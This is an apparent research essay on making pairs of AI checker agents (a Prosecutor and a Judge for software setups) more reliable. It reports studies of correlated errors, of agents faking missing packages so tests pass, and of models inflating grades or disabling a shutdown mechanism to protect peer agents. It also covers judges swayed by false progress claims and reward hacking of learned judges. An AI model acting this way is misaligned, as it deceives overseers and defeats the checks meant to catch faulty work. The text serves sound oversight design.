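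Accuracy matters as well as low correlation, since a poor checker can make unusual errors simply by making many. With the average accuracies in this experiment, two frontier models would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs. A frontier model and an open-weight one would also both be wrong on about 5%, because the open-weight model's additional errors cancel the benefit of the lower correlation. They would also disagree much more often than two frontier models, and someone would have to settle every disagreement.

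Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They concluded that using different model families "lowers error correlation but not the blind spot", which is the share of false claims that both models accept. They paired 15 open-weight models from five families and tested the pairs on five sets of true and false claims. They based most of the analysis on simple classifiers trained on each model's internal activity, rather than on the models' written answers.

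With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so model family poorly predicted how well a particular pair would work.

The formula explains why the benefit was so small. If each checker misses 20% of faults, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the replacement from another family misses 26% of faults, that share rises back to 9.8%.

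Kim and colleagues' finding that a shared developer matters is compatible with these results, because it concerns which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, not how many errors they share. A developer choosing a second checker should count the faults that both candidates miss, since knowing which company trained a model is a weak substitute for that count.

Two models may make the same mistakes even if they work on different principles. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no text. In the cases where Jev, a decision model, was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts had the same error. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have.

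Part of that overlap may come from the human labels. On six of the seven sets that used rating scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written down. In that case, the models may have applied a different standard rather than misjudged the work.

Wrong labels can also make independent errors look correlated, especially when the judges are accurate. Suppose two judges each choose the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually appear to err on the mislabelled cases, so their measured correlation will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation in their main group of open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.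 The correlation of 0.56 for the three frontier models is more vulnerable to label errors. Setup faults are easier to label reliably, because a person can run the command and see whether it crashes.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors without any labels. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and counting contradictions alone gave a lower bound of 2% to 11%. The method misses errors when the models consistently accept a false claim and reject its opposite. For software setups, an operator can learn more by deliberately breaking some working installations, as Sauron's developers did with recorded episodes.

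### Same-model and cross-model review

The models in these experiments judged short texts and did not have to search for anything. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested finding faults in finished work, which is closer to the Prosecutor's task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song compared ten ways of reviewing the work over 900 sessions. The reviewer was either the same Claude model or one of three models from other developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

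Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), and the difference is statistically significant. But on the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, in which case using it twice would work almost as well as using both models.

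Single reviews don't settle that either. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32% and Claude 29% when each worked in a new session, and the difference is not statistically significant. Song notes that this does not prove the two are equally good. Claude scored higher on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials, but he did not test whether those differences were significant.

In the reviews behind the 56.7% figure, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.31, so the two models tended to miss the same errors, even though the mixed pair found more than two Claude reviews did.

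Song himself reports most of the serious doubts about the data. The records of the Claude reviews come from his earlier work and contain no raw model output. In one run, Claude reviewed its work within the original session, and 92% of the fault descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded the run. He also excluded 14 failed sessions with other models. The remaining Claude records may be genuine, but nobody can check them against the original output.

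The headline comparison also used one of the more favourable combinations of runs. In three runs, Claude's reviews in a new session found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on the runs chosen, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the lowest result for mixed pairs was above the highest for Claude pairs, which is reassuring, though the combinations reuse the same few reviews.

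The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4. A program counted an error as found partly by matching keywords with a Korean description, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. People should recheck those matches before relying on the size of the gap. For now, the study gives a developer some reason to replace one of two same-model reviews with a review by a strong outside model, but little reason to prefer a mixed pair to two reviews by the stronger model.

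### One model in both roles

When SetupX's agents share a model, they can also share a misunderstanding, and the resulting error depends on which agents share it. If the setup agent and the Prosecutor do, they will probably produce a false pass that no Judge can prevent. A user worried about false passes should therefore first try running the Prosecutor on a different model from the setup agent.

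If the Prosecutor and Judge share a misunderstanding, the more likely result is a false alarm. In the earlier illustration, the Prosecutor files a false charge against 30% of sound setups and the Judge upholds 20% of those charges, so the false alarm rate is 6%. Suppose instead that the Judge errs on 20% of all sound setups, and that its errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the Prosecutor's. The false alarm rate rises to about 11%, because the Judge is more likely to err on setups that also mislead the Prosecutor. Using a different model as Judge could lower that rate.

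Running commands weakens such correlations. If `awx` crashes, the crash appears in the output whatever the model expected. But the model still relies on its own knowledge to choose the command and to decide who is responsible for a failure. For example, a model that thinks the setup agent isn't responsible for handling the change in setuptools might leave the crash unrepaired when acting as setup agent, then dismiss the charge when acting as Judge.

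Adding a second Prosecutor would reduce the share of faulty setups that are missed, as in the first table. If each Prosecutor misses 20% of faulty setups and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both miss only 8%. But if each also files false charges against 30% of sound setups, with the same correlation, the share of sound setups facing a charge rises from 30% to about 46%, which gives the Judge more work and more chances to make a mistake.

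The operator can also lower the correlation without a second model by dividing the search. Suppose one of 20 documented commands is broken and each Prosecutor tries five. If they try the same five, perhaps because those come first in the README, both miss the broken command 75% of the time. Choosing independently at random would reduce that to 56%, and giving each Prosecutor a different five would reduce it to 50%. In the last case the correlation is negative, about −0.33, because each Prosecutor skips the commands the other tries.

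### Faults of knowledge and faults of instruction

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the shared mistakes came from what the programmers did not know. But if the specification had wrongly required them to treat only an angle of zero as a straight line, everyone who followed it would have made the same error. The reference program would probably have made it too, so a million tests would not have revealed it.

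Checkers with the same incomplete instructions have a similar problem. The excerpts that Zhou and colleagues publish from the Prosecutor's and Judge's prompts include no instruction to check whether an installed package is genuine. A more knowledgeable model might check anyway, but there is no reason to count on it. Adding the instruction to the Prosecutor's prompt would be easier than changing the model, and probably more effective.

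Matter's experiments on fake packages support this, although he changed the instructions for setup agents, not verifiers. In his first trials, which had no general rule against fakes, agents running on GPT-4o, Qwen3.5 Plus, DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite faked the missing package in almost every run. He then gave different instructions to two models on his own minimal agent. The table shows how many of 16 runs involved cheating under each set of instructions.

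| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that names replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| The policy that names them and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |

Switching models made no difference without a countermeasure. Explicitly naming the forbidden act had a much larger effect on Luna than on Qwen, but the gap was smaller when the agent also had a way to report the problem. The effect of the instructions therefore depends on the model, and a developer who tests only the instructions or only the model could draw the wrong conclusion. Verifiers may comply more readily, since looking for fake packages does not conflict with a goal of making the tests pass.

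An experiment could test whether the Prosecutor in SetupX misses faults because of its instructions or because its model lacks knowledge. Researchers would collect faults that people have confirmed and the Prosecutor missed, then investigate each setup again in two ways: with a different model and the same prompt, and with the same model and an added general check, such as finding out where each package came from. If the added check is enough to reveal a fault, the original instructions probably caused the miss. If only the other model finds it, lack of knowledge is more likely. Repeating the original investigation unchanged would show how many of these faults the Prosecutor finds on a second try by chance.

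The researchers would also need to run both versions on sound setups, since a prompt that makes the Prosecutor more suspicious will find more faults and raise more false alarms. To compare pairs of checkers, they would need a new collection that includes the faults the Prosecutor catches. If each checker missed 20% of 200 faulty setups and both missed the same 8%, the 95% confidence interval for that 8% would be roughly 5% to 13%, just narrow enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from one of 0.6.

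## How one role can sway the other

Two checkers that share a model or a set of instructions can make the same mistake without any contact. In SetupX, the Prosecutor also reads the setup agent's record, the Judge reads the Prosecutor's charges, and all three depend on the same installation. One agent can therefore lead another to a conclusion it would not have reached alone.

### Collusion without salaries

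In economic models of bribery, people want money and fear punishment. Two instances of a language model have no salary, career or legal liability, so it is not obvious that a bribe or a threat of dismissal would influence them. But their training, or something they read during a task, may lead them to pursue an aim that nobody assigned.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, defines collusion as coordinating to pursue a secondary objective that differs from the group's main one, so agents can collude without any money involved. It measures the damage as regret, or how far the group falls short of the best result on its main objective. It examines messages and actions together, because agents could discuss a plan without carrying it out, or cooperate without discussing it.

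In SetupX, the main objective is a correct verdict, and the agents have little opportunity to negotiate because they exchange only the charges. A Prosecutor that favours the setup agent can still cause a false pass without any agreement, by filing no charge. A wrongful rejection needs both checkers, but it isn't clear what either would gain from it.

### Evaluators that protect other agents

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working at a fictional company would protect another AI agent when their assigned work would lead to its shutdown. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes two of the grading tasks. In one, a model scored 20 of the other agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. In the other, it graded a year of financial results from A to C, and steady losses warranted a C. In both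 tasks, an honest grade would lead to the other agent's shutdown.

All eight models showed some protective behaviour towards the agent, in some cases inflating its score. Nobody had asked them to protect it, and they had learned only how it had worked with them in the past. They protected cooperative agents more, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

The study's rates of up to 99% are weak evidence about grading, because the highest ones probably come from a task that involved disabling a shutdown mechanism. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash did this in 99.7% of trials with a friendly agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to do work that would lead to a shutdown, which an operator can at least see, unlike an inflated score.

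The replication covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with unchanged settings, their results also differed from the originals, possibly because Google had altered the model. Operators may therefore need to measure a checker's leniency again after an update.

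The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the results for the human and the AI agent did not differ significantly. Loyalty among AIs is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the models may be reluctant to give a grade that harms someone. The cause is still unknown, and Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team could not explain the behavior.

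These settings are artificial, and their rates don't carry over to setup checking. SetupX does not threaten the setup agent with shutdown, and the Prosecutor is prompted to be suspicious. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family, which includes SetupX's usual model, also showed less of this behaviour, though the trend was uneven. A designer can still take the easy precaution of leaving the setup agent's track record and the consequences of the verdict out of both checkers' prompts.

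Agents have also coordinated outside such tests. According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, OpenAI's internal agents built a message board and took unauthorised actions to help each other during an incident in which they hacked the company Hugging Face. Checkers that don't need to exchange messages should therefore have no shared place to leave them.

### Reassurance is more dangerous than accusation

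A Judge might accept a confident charge too readily, but Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that models accept reassurance more readily than accusations. They asked 11 model configurations whether C or C++ functions contained a security flaw, and gave them notes on each function in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that a necessary safety check was present, and others a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The model could refute both kinds by reading the code.

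Liu and Gao compared these notes with true notes about the same operations. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions, but with false assurances it found only 64%. Four of the seven models in a later replication lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 models. They raised the share of sound functions that deepseek-chat cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but possibly as few as 28% of the false assurances.

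A charge warns of a possible fault, so SetupX's Judge will probably examine it. The setup agent's assurances reach the Prosecutor instead. The Prosecutor reads the agent's record, which ends with a claim of success, before running its own tests. If a reassuring line in that record leads the Prosecutor to skip a test, a fault that the test would have found won't be reported to the Judge.

The Judge has a different weakness to worry about. Liu and Gao also had deepseek-chat check each claim separately against the code, with these results:

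| Type of claim | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarm | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurance | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True alarm | 45% | 31% | 24% |

When asked to check, deepseek-chat caught most false claims but also rejected almost half of the true alarms. If SetupX's Judge dismissed true charges at that rate, false passes in the earlier illustration would rise from 24% to 56%. The real figure should be much lower, because the Judge can start `awx` and watch it crash, whereas deepseek-chat could only read code.

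Persuasive writing can also mislead a judge even when it can see the work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with 800 recorded runs of web-browsing agents, rewriting the agents' reasoning but leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then judged the runs. A more confident tone raised the rate of false passes by 5 to 10 percentage points. Claims of progress that hadn't happened raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. With these claims added, GPT-4o approved about 56% of failed runs instead of 29%.

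In one run, the agent selected 31 March although the task required 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the run a failure. It changed its verdict after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the website had confirmed the correct date, even though the recorded action still showed 31 March.

These judges were older models and could not test anything themselves, so the figures probably overstate the risk for a current Prosecutor with a working container. But a setup record also mixes actions with commentary, and an agent's remark that it has "fixed the dependency problem" could have the same effect as the invented confirmation.

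Telling the checker to be suspicious only partly solves the problem. An explicit warning reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. When Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim to verify, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. The Prosecutor's instruction not to trust the other agents' reports may be similarly unreliable.

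A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call reviewed the function with the contradicted notes marked. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% on functions that Liu and Gao had not used before, and it did not lower the rate when the notes were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but that difference could be due to chance. SetupX could use the same method by having a separate agent test the main claims in the setup record before the Prosecutor reads it.

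### Training that pays for agreement

Zhou and colleagues did not train the Prosecutor or the Judge, but a developer who wanted better checkers might. Suppose each gives its own verdict on every setup, the Prosecutor is right 80% of the time and the Judge 90%, and their errors are independent. They would then agree on 74% of setups. If the developer rewards them for agreeing, the Judge can earn the reward every time by copying the Prosecutor, which lowers the Judge's accuracy from 90% to 80%. Training can produce this result without either agent intending it.

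Rewarding the Judge for matching a known correct answer removes the incentive to copy. Wang and colleagues trained the Judge this way in VeriCUA, the version with a separate Probe. They recorded the programmed test's result before the Probe touched the machine. The Probe's model stayed fixed, so it could not learn to return whatever evidence suited the Judge.

The trained Judge then supplied rewards for training a computer-using agent, so its mistakes could affect what the agent learned. During that training, the Judge's verdicts matched the programmed test on 81.4% of runs. Wrongly rejected successes and undecided cases can explain at most 5 of the remaining 18.6 percentage points, so the Judge must have rewarded failed work on at least 13% of runs. The agent still improved, solving 47.1% of tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.9% before training. That suggests the correct rewards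 outweighed the false ones in this case. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a learned judge does the scoring, the scoring process can itself become a target for manipulation.

A developer could instead reward the Prosecutor only for charges that prove valid. The scoring guide in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) comes close to this. A critic can score above 2 only by making a valid accusation about a concrete problem with an assistant's honesty or trustworthiness. Even accurate praise scores 2, so the critic gains little by going along with the assistant.

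A Prosecutor trained this way would also gain little from correctly reporting that an installation works. Unless someone checked its charges strictly, it might learn to accuse every setup. The guide would need other changes, because it gives no high marks for exposing incompetence, and most setup faults are probably honest mistakes. It also denies high marks for blaming the assistant for something the environment caused. That rule would carry over well, because SetupX's Judge has to make a similar distinction when it decides whether the setup agent is responsible for a failure.

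### What the Prosecutor leaves behind

Agents can also influence each other without communicating, by changing the container. Suppose the Prosecutor installs an older version of setuptools to confirm why `awx` crashes. The command then works when the Judge runs it, so the Judge dismisses a true charge. If the Prosecutor accidentally repaired the fault in one in ten such cases, false passes in the earlier illustration would rise from 24% to about 32%.

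The Prosecutor can also cause the opposite error, leading the Judge to uphold a false charge that a server doesn't start. If the Prosecutor leaves the server running, the Judge's attempt to start it may fail because the network port is already in use. Zhou and colleagues saw a conflict of this kind between two tasks in their tests with several connected repositories. While installing the security platform MISP, Qwen Code found port 80 occupied by a process left over from Saleor, an online-shop system.

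Files from the setup agent can mislead both checkers. An old test report might show passing tests even though a later change broke the installation, or a changed search path might make `python` start a different copy from the one the user will run. If both checkers rely on the same misleading file, their agreement adds no evidence.

Zhou and colleagues guard against some of this by making the In-Loop Verifier almost read-only. For example, its file-writing tool may only write to a temporary folder. The published excerpts from the Prosecutor's and Judge's prompts contain no such rules. Instructions alone would not be enough, because a test suite can create files or alter a database even when the agent running it isn't trying to change anything. A container that blocked all writing would prevent that, but tests that need to write would fail and could cause false alarms.

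### A fresh copy for each role

A better solution is to let each checker change its own copy of the container, then throw the copy away. SetupX already saves images of the container during the installation, so it could also save the finished container and start the Prosecutor and the Judge from separate copies. This would also prevent the checkers from leaving messages in a shared container.

The definition of a valid environment also requires a saved image. But Docker images contain files and settings, not running programs. If the setup agent had started a database server, someone would have to restart it in each new copy before the checks. The checkers would still need an outside source to detect a fake package.

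Wang and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem, because screenshots may not show unsaved edits and other temporary states on a live desktop. In their evaluation, they replayed the agent's recorded actions from a clean start before each verification attempt, so that one verifier's Probe could not affect another's. They used only runs that ended with the same result in all six trial repetitions. Within one attempt, though, a second round of probing starts from the state the first left. They also told the Probe not to modify anything, but did not measure how much each precaution helped.

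Researchers could measure how the Prosecutor affects the Judge's results in SetupX by running the Judge's commands for each charge in three containers: the one the Prosecutor used and two fresh copies. If the two copies give the same result but the used container gives a different one, the Prosecutor's changes are the likely cause. If the two copies give different results, the command is probably unreliable wherever it runs.

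### What to withhold from the Judge

To test a charge, the Judge needs a description of what failed, the command that shows it and the output the Prosecutor saw, but not an argument for a guilty verdict. Sauron's checker already works without the investigator's reasoning. The Judge that Wang and colleagues trained also sees little of the Probe's search, but it starts from the Probe's assessment, so a mistaken conclusion can still influence it.

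Withholding information can also make judgments less accurate. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agents' original reasoning lowered the share of successful runs that judges recognised, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate did not improve where the assurances had been false, and it fell by 10 points where the notes had been true. They also had the model review the code before it saw any notes and then reconsider, which raised detection under false assurances by only 5 points. A Judge that can run commands should be less affected by withheld reasoning, because it can gather the missing evidence itself.

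A small experiment could show whether wording affects the rulings of SetupX's Judge. Researchers would take charges that people had confirmed as true or false, write a neutral and a forceful version of each, and give each version to a new instance of the Judge in a fresh container. If the Judge upheld 20% of 100 false charges in the neutral version and 35% in the forceful one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The operator could respond by requiring the Prosecutor to submit only the command, its output and a one-sentence claim.
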